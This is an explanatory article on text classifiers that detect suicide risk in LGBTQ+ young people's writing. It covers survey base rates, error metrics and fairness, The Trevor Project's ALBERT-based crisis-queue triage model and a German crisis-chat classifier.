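# Detecting suicide risk in the writing of LGBTQ+ young people: data, errors and validation

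## Who is at risk, and how a text classifier's errors are counted

Suicide risk detection from text uses a computer program to estimate from someone's writing whether they are thinking about suicide or are likely to attempt it. Helplines, schools, technology companies and university researchers have applied such programs to crisis chats, questionnaire answers, social media posts, school accounts and conversations with chatbots. Most are text classifiers, which assign each text to a category such as high or standard risk. A flag is an output that marks a text or a person for attention.

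LGBTQ+ youth are people aged about 13 to 24 who are lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender, queer or questioning, or of another sexual or gender minority. They report suicidal thoughts far more often than their peers do. A classifier's mistake can also harm them more, because an adult who opens a flagged message may learn from it that the writer is gay or transgender. Revealing this without the writer's consent is called outing, and for a teenager with hostile parents it can be dangerous in itself.

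### Thoughts, attempts and deaths

Suicidal ideation covers any thought of ending one's life, from a passing wish to be dead to a plan. The latest American figures come from the *2025 U.S. National Survey on the Mental Health of LGBTQ+ Young People*, published in 2026 by The Trevor Project, a nonprofit that runs phone, text and chat crisis lines for LGBTQ+ youth. Its researchers surveyed 16,667 people aged 13 to 24 online between March and October 2025, recruiting them through social media advertisements, influencers, partner organisations and the nonprofit's own channels. In the previous year, 36% had seriously considered suicide and 10% had attempted it. Among those under 18, the figures were 45% and 15%.

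In the UK, *Understanding protective and risk factors in preventing suicide among LGBTQ+ youth* (McDermott, Cahill and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 9,666 people in the same age range who responded to advertisements on Meta's platforms and TikTok in April and May 2023. The researchers set quotas for nation, ethnicity, poverty and sex assigned at birth, but most respondents were still white and there were too few transgender women.

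Both samples consist of volunteers, so they can be checked against a survey that picks its respondents at random. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs such a survey, the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, in American high schools every two years. The Trevor Project copied the CDC's questions on suicide so that it could compare teenagers in its own sample with the students the CDC surveyed in 2023.

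| Survey | Who answered | Considered suicide in past year | Attempted suicide in past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Trevor Project, US, 2025 | 16,667 LGBTQ+ youth, 13–24 | 36% | 10% |
| Same survey, teenagers only | 2,160 cisgender lesbian, gay, bisexual and questioning, 13–18 | 32% | 9% |
| CDC, US, 2023 | 4,346 lesbian, gay, bisexual and questioning high school students | 41% | 20% |
| The Trevor Project, teenagers only | 2,477 transgender, 13–18 | 49% | 16% |
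| CDC, US, 2023 | 612 transgender high school students | 53% | 26% |
| McDermott and colleagues, UK, 2023 | 9,666 LGBTQ+ youth, 13–24 | 59% | 19% |

(Cisgender people are those whose gender matches the sex on their birth record.)

The Trevor Project's survey found lower rates than the comparison survey, and its attempt rate for cisgender students was less than half as high, even though a suicide prevention charity that advertises for respondents might be expected to attract the most distressed. Timing may explain some of the gap. According to the CDC's *Youth Health in Focus* (2026), fewer high school students considered, planned or attempted suicide in 2025 than in 2023, but a national decline would have to be very steep to halve the attempt rate. The Trevor Project also discarded more than half of its eligible respondents, most of them for failing a validity check that included spending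 at least five minutes on the questions, and nobody knows how they differed from those who were kept.

The CDC's 2025 report largely omits disparities among student groups, according to Education Week's *CDC's Latest Youth Behavior Report Offers a Narrower Look at Teen Health*, so a comparison with heterosexual students has to use the 2023 data. About 13% of heterosexual students that year had seriously considered suicide, a CDC figure cited in QNotes Carolinas' *The problem isn't being LGBTQ*.

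The higher British figure for suicidal thoughts is not directly comparable with the American ones. McDermott's team asked whether people had considered attempting suicide, while the American question adds the word "seriously". The British respondents were also younger, with a mean age of 17, whereas two-thirds of The Trevor Project's sample were 18 or over. This age difference matters a good deal. The Children's Partnership's *LGBTQ+ Youth Health & Well-Being* (2026) summarises a California school survey of 2023–2025 in which 36% of lesbian, gay and bisexual 7th graders had seriously considered suicide in the past year, compared with 23% of 11th graders.

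Suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths are separate outcomes, and each has its own base rate, the share of a group that has the condition. In the 2025 American survey, more than three times as many people had considered suicide as had attempted it. Deaths are orders of magnitude rarer. Suicide kills roughly 14 in every 100,000 Americans aged 15 to 24 each year, while 9.5% of high school students in the CDC's 2023 survey reported an attempt. The suicide rate for LGBTQ+ youth is hard to establish because the standard American death certificate has no field for sexual orientation, and surveys can't count people who have died. A program's success at detecting suicidal thoughts therefore doesn't show that it can predict attempts, let alone deaths.

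Even the word "considered" covers a wide range of suicidal thoughts. Clinicians who need a finer measure use the Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS, or Columbia scale), a standard interview that grades thoughts and behaviour. Its five grades of thought range from a wish to be dead, through active thoughts of suicide without intent to act, to a specific plan with intent to carry it out. For behaviour, it distinguishes preparations, attempts that the person or someone else stopped, and actual attempts. The surveys in the table used yes-or-no questions and simple counts instead, so someone who briefly considered suicide once and someone who plans to attempt it tomorrow would give the same answer to the question on thoughts.

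### Minority stress, and why group risk is a poor guide to individuals

Being gay or transgender does not in itself make a person suicidal. Researchers mostly explain the higher rates with Ilan Meyer's 2003 theory of minority stress, which holds that stigma, discrimination and violence add to the ordinary stresses of life for members of a minority and damage their mental health. Survey evidence is consistent with the theory. In the American sample, 22% of those who had suffered physical threats or harm over their identity had attempted suicide in the past year, compared with 7% of the rest. In Britain, McDermott and colleagues estimated that having at least one trusted adult was associated with a probability of suicidal ideation 23 percentage points lower, after allowing for other kinds of support. Both surveys collected data at a single point in time, so neither can establish causation.

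Nine in ten of The Trevor Project's respondents had not attempted suicide in the past year, so belonging to this group does not identify who is in danger. Narrowing the group helps only to a limited extent. Of the experiences in the survey, conversion therapy (an effort to change someone's sexual orientation or gender identity) was associated with the highest attempt rate, 25%. But only 6% of respondents had undergone it, and they made up about 15% of those who had attempted suicide. A rule that flagged everyone with a history of conversion therapy would be wrong about three-quarters of the people it flagged and would miss about 85% of those who had attempted suicide.

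A group's average risk does not show which of its members are at risk, which is why reading what individuals write is appealing. For the same reason, any program that raises its risk estimate whenever the word "trans" appears is suspect, because it only reproduces the group average.

### Who gets help, and who does not

A flag is useful only if help follows it, and many LGBTQ+ youth who want help do not get it. In *Crisis line use and mental health care access among LGBTQ+ young people*, Nath, Matthews and colleagues (2025) analysed an earlier Trevor Project survey of 18,663 people aged 13 to 24, recruited through advertisements on Instagram, Facebook and TikTok in late 2023. Of those who answered the question, 84% had wanted counselling in the past year, and half of these had received it. The share who received it was 54% among white respondents and 40% among Black respondents, and was somewhat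 lower among people under 18 than among adults. By 2025, 44% of those who wanted counselling in The Trevor Project's survey had not received it, but that survey recruited differently, which may explain part of the fall from half.

The most common reason people gave was fear of talking to anyone about their mental health (42%), followed by cost (40%). Another 37% said they needed a parent's or caregiver's permission, and 31% feared that asking for help would lead to a call to the police or being hospitalized against their will. Among transgender boys and men, 46% had that fear. A program that reads private messages and alerts an adult could bring about what these young people were trying to avoid. Many of them are also careful about who knows they are LGBTQ+. In the 2025 survey, 56% of 13- to 17-year-olds with a regular doctor had not told that doctor, and only 52% of all respondents said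 their home supported their identity. The British researchers waived parental consent so that young people could take part even if their families did not know.

Crisis hotlines reach fewer people than therapy does, but those people are at much higher risk. In Nath and colleagues' sample, 10% of those who had received care had used a hotline. Three-quarters of these hotline users had seriously considered suicide in the past year, compared with 46% of people in face-to-face therapy and 40% of those in online therapy. After adjustment for age, ethnicity, identity, income and region, hotline users had 3.77 times the odds of suicidal ideation (95% confidence interval 3.11 to 4.56) and 3.21 times the odds of an attempt. This is most likely because people call when things are worst, as Nath and colleagues note, and they warn against taking the figures as a sign that hotlines fail. Their sample was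 also not random, and they did not use the Columbia scale.

In 2022 the US national 988 lifeline added an option, "Press 3", that connected LGBTQ+ youth with specially trained counsellors. The federal government closed it in July 2025. In *Trump killed the LGBTQ+ youth suicide lifeline*, Black (2026) mourns the closure and says the service had supported more than 1.5 million people. Black runs The Trevor Project, which had been a partner in the service and so has an interest in its return. LGBTQ+ callers to 988 now go into the general queue, although Illinois and California have announced efforts of their own. Nath and colleagues cite earlier research in which nearly half the callers to an LGBTQ+ youth line said they would not have contacted any other kind of line. Some of the writing has also moved to AI chatbots. In Project SPARK, a study in which The Trevor Project follows 1,689 LGBTQ+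 youth over time, 40% had at some point used one for mental health support.

### From a text to a flag

To build a classifier, developers need texts and a label for each one, which is the category a person or another model gave it. A counsellor may have assigned the label after an hour's conversation, or the writer may have supplied it by answering a questionnaire. Often, though, it comes from an annotator who read one post and knew nothing else about its author. The source matters a great deal, because a classifier trained on annotators' guesses can become very good at reproducing them and score very well on a test labelled the same way, even if the guesses were wrong.

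Next comes training. In one of the simplest designs, logistic regression, the program counts how often each word occurs in a text and combines the counts into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))

Here each x is the count for one word, each w is that word's weight, and b sets the starting level. Training goes through the labelled texts many times, adjusting the weights until high-risk texts score close to 1 and the others close to 0. Word counts miss context, so "dying" in "dying laughing" adds as much to the score as it does in a farewell note. Neural language models replace the counts with numbers computed from the whole passage, so the same word can affect the score differently in different sentences. Whatever the design, developers then test the classifier on labelled texts they held back from training.

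To turn a score into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold, say 0.7, above which the system raises a flag. A lower threshold catches more people in danger but also flags more people who are not.

Many current systems start from a language model already trained on large amounts of general text. Developers can fine-tune the model, continuing its training on their own labelled examples until it returns a score for this one task. Or they can leave it unchanged and give it a prompt, a plain-language instruction such as a request to rate a message from 0 to 4 for suicide risk. Prompting needs no training set, which is useful where labelled crisis messages are scarce and private. However, the ratings can shift after a small change to the prompt or an update by the company that supplies the model, and they come without a tuned threshold for deciding which messages to flag. A prompted model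 needs labelled texts for testing as much as a fine-tuned one does, but developers can easily skip that step because the model runs without them.

Detecting suicidal ideation in a text differs from forecasting a later attempt. A detection label records whether the person was thinking of suicide when they wrote the text. A forecasting label records whether they later made an attempt, so researchers must follow people for weeks or years to get it. Few do, because follow-up is slow and expensive and people drop out. Ideation is also a weak stand-in for a later attempt. In Project SPARK, 38% of participants had considered suicide at the start, and The Trevor Project found that the rate stayed high over two years. When so many people report such thoughts year after year, researchers cannot tell from the thoughts alone who will make an attempt, or when.

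### Counting the errors

A flag can be right or wrong, and so can the absence of one. Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of true cases that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves alone. Both start from people whose condition is known. A counsellor looking at a screen is in the opposite position: the flag is known and the condition is not. The counsellor's question is what share of flags are true cases, and the answer is the positive predictive value, or precision. It depends on the base rate as well as on the classifier:

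precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

If a classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% is run on 10,000 people, 1% of whom are suicidal, it correctly flags 80 of the 100 who are suicidal and wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 who are not. Only 7.5% of its 1,070 flags are correct. If 20% of the people are suicidal, the same classifier produces 1,600 correct flags and 800 false ones, so two-thirds of its flags are correct.

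| Base rate | True flags | False flags | Missed cases | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 20 | 7.5% | 0.14 |
| 10% | 800 | 900 | 200 | 47% | 0.59 |
| 20% | 1,600 | 800 | 400 | 67% | 0.73 |
| 50% | 4,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 89% | 0.84 |

F1, in the last column, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and researchers often report it as their headline result. It changes with the base rate because precision does. Researchers often build test sets in which half the texts are high-risk, since rare cases are hard to learn from. A classifier with an F1 of 0.84 on such a set can have an F1 of only 0.14 in a population where one person in a hundred is in danger. Accuracy is also misleading. At a base rate of 1%, the classifier in the example classifies about 90% of people correctly, while a program that never flagged anyone would be correct for 99%.

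The 10% and 20% rows match the past-year attempt rates in The Trevor Project's full sample and among the CDC's lesbian, gay, bisexual and questioning students, respectively. The disagreement between the two surveys is unresolved, so a hypothetical tool that looked for past-year attempts could be correct in about half of its flags or about two-thirds, depending on which rate is used. Deaths are so much rarer that nearly all flags would be wrong. At 14 deaths per 100,000 people a year, the same classifier would flag 11 of the 14 people who died, along with about 10,000 who did not.

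Two other measures, AUC and calibration, do not depend on the base rate in this direct way, or on any one threshold. AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a random true case a higher score than a random non-case; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. It measures how well the classifier ranks people, but not how many false flags a school would have to handle. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the people to whom it gives a 30% probability turn out to be cases. A model can rank people well and still be badly calibrated, typically because it learned from a population with a different base rate.

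The right base rate depends on the period and on what the program scans. About 41% of the lesbian, gay, bisexual and questioning students in the CDC's sample had considered suicide within a year. Far fewer will be in immediate danger on a given day, and the share of essays, searches and emails in a school's accounts that express suicidal thoughts will be smaller still. Even 1% may be too high an estimate for a school. The rate will be much higher for a crisis line, since people contact it because something is wrong.

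The consequences of a flag also differ between the two settings. On a helpline, everyone in the queue is already waiting for a counsellor, and a flag moves a person forward. The 800 people flagged by mistake get help a little sooner, while others wait longer. The more worrying error there is the failure to flag 400 suicidal people, who are left waiting behind those who were flagged. In a school, each of the 990 false flags may lead to an adult reading a student's private writing, a call home, or perhaps a visit from the police, and there are about twelve false flags for every correct one. A tool that is worth having on a helpline can therefore do more harm than good in a school. Raising the threshold would help the school somewhat. If that increased specificity to 99% and reduced sensitivity to 50%, there would be 99 false flags and 50 true ones, but half of the suicidal students would go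 unnoticed. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much weight is given to a missed case relative to a false alarm. A measure called net benefit makes this weighting explicit.

A classifier's overall specificity can also hide differences between groups. In the California survey, 16% of students were LGBTQ+ or unsure of their orientation or gender. Suppose a classifier reacts to words about identity, so that its specificity is 80% for those students and about 92% for everyone else. Its specificity across the whole school is still 90%, which the vendor can truthfully advertise. But about 320 of the 990 students flagged by mistake, or 32%, would come from that 16% of the school. Detecting this disparity requires calculating error rates separately for each group, with enough people in each. Schools would need to know who is LGBTQ+, which most do not record and many students would not want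 them to.

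## The Trevor Project's model for ordering its crisis queue

In 2019 and 2020, The Trevor Project worked with staff on loan from Google to build a model to order its crisis queue. The model used what people typed when they first contacted the charity's chat and text services to assign them to a priority or standard queue.

Until then, the charity had answered people in the order they arrived. The average wait in mid-2019 was under five minutes, according to Nextgov's *The AI That Could Help Curb Youth Suicide* (2019). At busy times, though, the young people writing in outnumbered the available counsellors, and someone close to an attempt could wait behind a dozen people in no immediate danger. John Callery, who ran the charity's technology, told VentureBeat that the charity couldn't effectively identify the people at highest risk using keywords.

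Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm, gave The Trevor Project $1.5 million in May 2019. The charity was one of 20 winners from more than 2,600 applicants, according to its *AI to Aid in Suicide Prevention Efforts for LGBTQ Youth* (2019). Eleven Google employees worked on the project without charge for up to six months, and Google.org later gave another $1.2 million (Google, *How The Trevor Project is using AI to help prevent suicide*). The fullest technical account, *How The Trevor Project assesses LGBTQ youth suicide risk with TensorFlow* (Lee, Fichter and colleagues, 2020), is by two engineers at the charity and two at Google. Nearly all public information about the model therefore comes from the people who made or paid for it.

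### Four questions and a counsellor's label

The model's input was a short form with four questions. Two were yes-or-no questions about whether the person had attempted suicide before and whether they were having thoughts of suicide. The third asked how upset they were and offered five options. The last was an open question, "What's going on?" According to VentureBeat, only the two questions about suicide were compulsory, so people could join the queue without writing anything.

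The yes-or-no questions alone are a poor way to order a crisis queue, because so many people in it will answer yes. *988 Lifeline and Crisis Services Use Among LGBTQ+ Young People*, The Trevor Project's analysis of its 2025 survey, reports that 69% of respondents who had used a hotline or crisis service in the past year had seriously considered suicide in that year, and 26% had attempted it. These figures cover every kind of hotline and a whole year, so the share who would report suicidal thoughts on the charity's form may be quite different, though it is unlikely to be small.

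The labels came later. Once a counsellor had talked with someone, they carried out a clinical risk assessment and recorded the result. The team matched that result to the answers the same person had given on the form. High or imminent risk meant that the person should have been in the priority queue. The model thus learned to predict, from a few lines of text, what a counsellor would conclude after a full conversation. (Classifiers that read whole conversations have much more to go on, but they cannot order a queue of people who have yet to talk to anyone.)

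These labels record a counsellor's judgement of risk that day, and the team did not follow people to see who later attempted suicide. The labels also leave out everyone who left the queue before reaching a counsellor. If people in the worst distress are the quickest to leave, the training data contain too few of them.

Before training, software replaced names, places and other identifying details with placeholders. Only the small group working on the project could see the cleaned data. Lee and colleagues write that the data and the model stayed within the charity's systems and that Google had no access to either. Placeholders stop a model from learning a teenager's name, but an account of coming out at a small school could still identify its writer to anyone who was there. Kendra Gaunt, who managed the charity's data and AI products, told VentureBeat as general advice that teams can simulate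 attacks on their own systems to find such leaks. Lee and colleagues do not mention doing this.

### Training in three stages

The team compared several designs, including an older kind of neural network that processes a text word by word in both directions. It chose ALBERT, a compact language model from Google, mainly because ALBERT performed best when the threshold was low enough to catch most high-risk people. ALBERT also uses the same weights in each layer. This makes it cheaper to run, which matters to a charity, and less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data that do not hold for new cases (overfitting).

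Google had already completed the first stage, pre-training the model on a large amount of text from the web. In pre-training, a program hides some of the words in a passage, the model predicts them from the rest, and the program adjusts the model's weights to reduce the errors. Nobody has to label the text, so the amount of it can be almost unlimited.

For the second stage, the team continued pre-training the model on the charity's anonymised chat transcripts and posts from TrevorSpace, its social network for LGBTQ+ youth. These texts had no risk labels either, but they were useful because LGBTQ+ youth had written them, often about the same troubles that people describe on the intake form. Most web pages have little to do with being misgendered at school or coming out to a parent. Lee and colleagues found that this step improved the model significantly, though they give no figure.

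In the third stage, the team fine-tuned the model on the labelled intake forms. At first, ALBERT processed only the answer to "What's going on?" The other answers entered the classifier separately as one-hot vectors, which are rows of zeros with a single 1 marking the chosen option. The team then tried writing out those questions and answers as a dialogue between a counsellor and the young person, and placing it before the open answer so that ALBERT could process the whole form as one passage.

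Putting the answers in a single passage also brought a significant improvement. A likely reason is that the answers affect one another's meaning, and the model can use these combinations more easily when it reads them together. For example, a "no" to the question about suicidal thoughts is more believable when a complaint about exams follows it than when the person goes on to write that everyone would be better off without them.

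Fine-tuning was difficult because the labels were noisy and high-risk people were a small minority, which the team had to correct for during training. The model did best when it updated its weights after about eight forms, far fewer than the hardware could have handled. Lee and colleagues suspect that the noise kept the model from overfitting and that small batches strengthened this effect.

### Why the team simulated the queue

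Lee and colleagues wanted to reduce the time a high-risk person waits for a counsellor, a more concrete measure than the F1 or AUC that developers usually use to compare classifiers. They wrote a simulation that estimated this wait from past traffic, the share of people at high risk, the number of counsellors available, and the model's precision and recall.

The simulation was too slow to run every time training adjusted the model's weights, so the team used precision at 80% and 90% recall instead. Precision at 80% recall is the share of the model's flags that are correct when the threshold is set to flag 80% of high-risk people. Because recall is fixed, every model being compared misses the same share of high-risk people, and the better model puts fewer other people in the priority queue. After training, the team ran the simulation for every possible threshold and chose the one that gave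 high-risk people the shortest wait.

A simplified example shows why the last step was necessary. Suppose 100 people are waiting, 10 of them at high risk, and counsellors take one person each minute. If they answer in order of arrival, and risk has nothing to do with when people arrived, everyone waits 50.5 minutes on average. Now suppose a model with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.4 sorts the queue. It flags 20 people, 8 of whom are at high risk. Counsellors see these 20 first, after an average of 10.5 minutes, and the other 80 after an average of 60.5 minutes. The average for all 10 high-risk people is

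(8 × 10.5 + 2 × 60.5) / 10 = 20.5 minutes

The model cut their average wait by 30 minutes, but the two people it missed wait 60.5 minutes, ten minutes longer than they would have without it.

More generally, if N people are waiting, the model flags F of them and its recall is r, the average wait for high-risk people is

(F + 1) / 2 + (1 − r) × N / 2

The first term is the average wait within the priority queue, which grows by half a minute with every extra flag. The second is the wait added by misses, since a person in the standard queue waits N/2 minutes longer on average than one in the priority queue. In this example, raising recall from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts the second term by 5 minutes. This shortens the average wait for high-risk people only if it adds fewer than 10 flags, which means that precision must stay above 0.3. If precision drops to 0.25, the model catches one more high-risk person,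 but the priority queue grows to 36 people and that average wait rises to 23.5 minutes.

| How counsellors order the 100 people | Size of priority queue | Average wait, all 10 high-risk people | Average wait, high-risk people missed | Average wait, other 90 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 0 | 50.5 min | – | 50.5 min |
| Model, recall 0.8 and precision 0.4 | 20 | 20.5 min | 60.5 min | 53.8 min |
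| Model, recall 0.9 and precision 0.25 | 36 | 23.5 min | 68.5 min | 53.5 min |
| Priority for all who report suicidal thoughts (here 60 people, 9 at high risk) | 60 | 35.5 min | 80.5 min | 52.2 min |
| Perfect model | 10 | 5.5 min | – | 55.5 min |

None of these rules shortens the average wait, which is 50.5 minutes across all 100 people in every row. Any time the high-risk group saves is added to the waits of the others, but they are so numerous that each waits only a few minutes longer. This is a strong argument for triage on a helpline.

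In a real queue, people keep arriving, and the charity's counsellors took everyone in the priority queue before anyone in the standard one. Newcomers flagged by the model would therefore go ahead of a high-risk person it had missed, however long that person had been waiting. Lee and colleagues do not describe a maximum wait after which someone in the standard queue moves up. Such a rule would be a simple protection against the model's worst errors.

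The benefit also depends on the length of the queue. With five people waiting, one of them at high risk, even a perfect model could only reduce that person's expected wait from three minutes to one. When a counsellor is free, the model makes no difference.

### The fairness check

For each finished model, the team calculated false positive and false negative rates in more than 20 demographic categories. A false negative is a high-risk person left in the slower queue. Gaunt told VentureBeat that the charity's fairness measures covered sexual orientation, gender identity, race, ethnicity and combinations of these.

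The team's standard was that the model should favour or disfavour no group more often than the previous system did. This is a sensible test for deciding whether to replace that system, because rejecting an imperfect improvement would leave everyone with something worse. However, a model can pass it without treating groups equally. Suppose the old system missed 40% of high-risk transgender people and 20% of high-risk cisgender people, and a new model missed 35% and 10%. The model could pass because both groups would be better off, but high-risk transgender people would go from being twice as likely as their cisgender peers to be missed to three and a half times as likely.

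It is also not entirely clear what the previous system was. A queue in order of arrival makes no predictions, so it has no false positives or negatives to compare. Lee and colleagues also write that the model was less biased than a baseline classifier that used only multiple-choice answers, and they may have meant this comparison. They do not publish the error rates for any group under either system.

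The data for such a check had gaps, because the charity's chat form let people decline to give their sexual orientation, gender identity and ethnicity, and the text service did not ask. Unless the team had this information from another source, its check covered only chat users who chose to answer. It would have missed young people who are guarded about their identity, even with an LGBTQ+ charity. Some of the more than 20 categories may also have had too few high-risk people for a reliable error rate.

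### Similar answers, opposite labels

The form did not predict the counsellors' assessments very well, which is the limitation Lee and colleagues stress most. Two people could give very similar answers but receive opposite labels after talking in depth with a counsellor. For instance, one might disclose a plan during the conversation, while the other turned out to want advice about a break-up.

No model can separate people whose answers are the same. If 100 people fill in the form in almost identical ways and 30 of them are at high risk, the best available prediction is 30% for each. A threshold below 30% produces 70 false flags, while a threshold above it misses all 30 high-risk people. A larger language model might pick up subtler differences in wording, but it could not recover what people had left out. Lee and colleagues suggest improving the questions to get more informative answers.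 That could well help more than any change to the model, although a longer form would be harder for someone in crisis to complete.

Some of the model's error may come from the labels, because counsellors can disagree about the same person. Lee and colleagues do not report how often two counsellors would reach the same assessment, so it is hard to know how much of the error comes from the form and how much from inconsistent labelling.

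The greater weakness is the lack of published results. Lee and colleagues state that the model outperformed the multiple-choice baseline and that the charity could now connect young people with help faster. They give no precision, recall or AUC, and no waiting times from before or after the change. They also don't report whether people in the priority queue fared better as a result. The design is careful and waiting time is a better target than most, but outsiders cannot judge how well the model worked.

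The Trevor Project is unusually well placed to measure its model's errors, because a counsellor eventually assesses everyone who keeps waiting, whichever queue they are in. In a school, nobody assesses students the software doesn't flag, so its misses stay hidden. The charity could use its ordinary records to count both misses and false alarms, and to compare how long high-risk people waited with how long they would have waited in order of arrival. The count would leave out people who gave up waiting.

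### Whether the model is still in use

VentureBeat described the model as being in use. In a 2021 press release, The Trevor Project listed an "AI-powered Risk Assessment tool" among the results of its work with Google.org. The release was mainly about a different system, the Crisis Contact Simulator, which simulates a distressed teenager so that trainee counsellors can practise and has no role in ordering the queue. There appears to be no public record after 2021 of whether the charity still uses the triage model, has retrained it or has retired it.

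Long waits continued after the model was built. Josh Weaver, the charity's vice president of marketing until November 2022, put the average wait at about three minutes but said it often exceeded 30 minutes at night and on weekends, according to OutSFL's *Trevor Project in Crisis Amid Financial Woes, Staff Dissension, 'Union Busting'* (2023). Another employee spoke of waits of up to a couple of hours at peak times. A mother in North Carolina said she waited 47 minutes on the chat service on behalf of her gay son without getting an answer. Many of the investigation's sources were anonymous, and it appeared during a bitter dispute over layoffs, so its account may be one-sided. If the waits were as long as these people said, triage was especially useful, but it does not add counsellors, and a person who gives up after half an hour gets no help however the queue is ordered.

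In 2022, hoax callers overwhelmed the charity's hotline and added to the wait for people who needed help, according to PinkNews' *LGBTQ+ suicide helpline inundated with harassment from conservatives, staff say* (2023). The triage model covered chat and text, not phone calls, but it relied on self-reported information, so it had no independent way to detect a hoax.

### How the 988 option changed demand

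The need to order a crisis queue depends on how many people are in it, and federal policy has changed that number several times since 2022. The "Press 3" option on the national 988 lifeline began in September 2022 as a pilot for people under 25, with The Trevor Project as its only provider. It expanded to seven crisis centres in 2023. Answered contacts grew from 1,752 a month when the pilot began to 69,057 in May 2025, according to Good Morning America. The Trevor Project handled nearly half of all contacts, including more than 231,000 in 2024.

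Waits on the federal option varied by channel. Between December 2023 and March 2024, callers to the LGBTQ+ line waited about a minute on average, compared with about 30 seconds on the general line, according to KFF's *Utilization of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline's LGBTQ Service* (2024). On the LGBTQ+ line, 21% of calls ended before a counsellor answered, compared with 11% on the general line. Text and chat users waited less on the LGBTQ+ service than on the general one. With average waits this short, triage would have helped little outside peak times, which monthly averages don't show.

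The Trevor Project ran its own services separately from its work for 988, and they had their own counsellors. The triage model predates the federal 988 option by about two years, and no public account describes the model's use on 988 contacts. A young person who cannot get through on one line may still try the other.

On 17 July 2025 the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), the federal agency that oversees 988, closed the option. It said the money had run out and that it would "no longer silo" LGBTQ+ callers. The Trevor Project had to lay off counsellors who had worked on the federal service, but its own phone, chat and text lines stayed open (The Trevor Project, *Closed*, 2025). Congress then directed SAMHSA to spend $33.1 million to restore the option.

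Vibrant Emotional Health, the nonprofit that administers 988, accepted bids only from "current and active" members of its network. That excluded The Trevor Project, which had lost its active status because the government had closed the service it provided, according to ABC News' *988's LGBTQ+ hotline to relaunch* (2026). The charity applied anyway. Vibrant's network turned it down, according to The Advocate's *Trump admin rejects The Trevor Project from restored LGBTQ+ 988 crisis lifeline*, and SAMHSA did not explain why.

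The 988 option for LGBTQ+ youth reopened on 30 September 2026 (Sugg, 2026, *LGBTQ+ youth crisis hotline is reinstated in the US*). Callers can again ask for a specially trained counsellor, after more than 14 months with only the general service. It is uncertain how the restored service will treat transgender callers. SAMHSA must run it in line with a 2025 executive order under which the federal government recognises only two sexes. In August, the agency did not answer The Advocate's question about whether counsellors may use transgender callers' names and pronouns. When the magazine asked again at the reopening, the health department cited "gender ideology extremism" in its reply (The Advocate, 2026, *Trump restores 988 LGBTQ+ youth crisis line*).

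The reopening could therefore draw some people back to 988 and shorten the charity's waits. But transgender youth may avoid a federal line they distrust and turn to the charity instead, which would change both who is waiting and how many. In The Trevor Project's survey, transgender and nonbinary users of the earlier service already had 31% lower odds than cisgender users of finding it at least moderately helpful (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio 0.50 to 0.93).

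The best threshold for a triage model depends on the share of people waiting who are at high risk. If 30 of the 100 people in the earlier example were at high risk instead of 10, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag about 33 people. High-risk people would then wait about 27 minutes on average instead of 20.5, because more of them would compete for the same counsellors. The charity's engineers chose their threshold by simulating the traffic and staffing of 2020 or earlier. If the model is still running, they would need to repeat that simulation with current figures.

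## Classifiers trained on youth crisis-chat transcripts

The Trevor Project's triage model used only a short intake form, but other teams have trained classifiers on transcripts of crisis conversations. These classifiers cannot rank people who are still waiting to chat, but they could alert a supervisor during a difficult chat, help a service choose whom to contact again, or find conversations where a counsellor forgot to record a risk.

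The most detailed of these studies on young people is *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* (Thomas, Lucht and colleagues, 2025). It used 1,348 sessions held between November 2021 and April 2022 on krisenchat, a German chat service for people up to age 25. The users were 14 to 25 years old, with a mean age of 17.9. krisenchat's research department took part in the study.

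### How the krisenchat classifier works

Three raters practised using the Columbia scale on 50 other conversations, then rated the study's sessions independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They sorted the sessions into three classes. The first was "not suicidal". The second, here called milder ideation, covered a wish to be dead and thoughts of suicide with no method in mind. The third, advanced engagement, covered thoughts of a specific method, an intention to act, preparations and attempts.

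Three trained readers should give more reliable labels than one hurried counsellor, although the article does not report how often the readers agreed before their discussion. The readers and the classifier worked from the same transcripts, so neither could know what the young person had left out. The study therefore tests whether a program can reproduce an expert's reading of a chat.

The classifier first uses XLM-RoBERTa, a language model pre-trained on web text in 100 languages, to turn each message in a session into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents the message's meaning. A recurrent network then processes the embeddings in order and updates its memory after each one, so a later message can change the effect of an earlier one. The last layers convert that memory into a probability for each class.

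For comparison, the team trained a second network on word vectors, which represent each German word by its own set of 300 numbers, regardless of context. "Schluss" (end) therefore has the same vector whether someone has ended a relationship or wants to end their life.

| Class | Transformer: precision | Recall | AUC | Word vectors: precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not suicidal | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
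| Milder ideation | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Advanced engagement | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

The transformer had an AUC of 0.89, averaged over the classes, and an accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.77 and 0.61 for the word vectors. It classified every non-suicidal session correctly, and nearly all its mistakes confused the two suicidal classes. It put 28% of the sessions with advanced engagement in a lower class, which is the more dangerous mistake. Counsellors can usually tell that a chat is about suicide, so they would benefit more from help with judging how far someone has gone, but the classifier was weakest at this.

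The team used Shapley values to estimate how much each word shifted a prediction, by comparing many combinations of words with and without it. References to oneself, negation, low self-esteem, isolation and an emphasis on problems pushed predictions towards milder ideation. Advanced engagement had these features too, as well as absolutist language (words such as "always" and "never") and frequent references to methods and injuries. Thomas and colleagues illustrate these patterns with invented chats to protect users.

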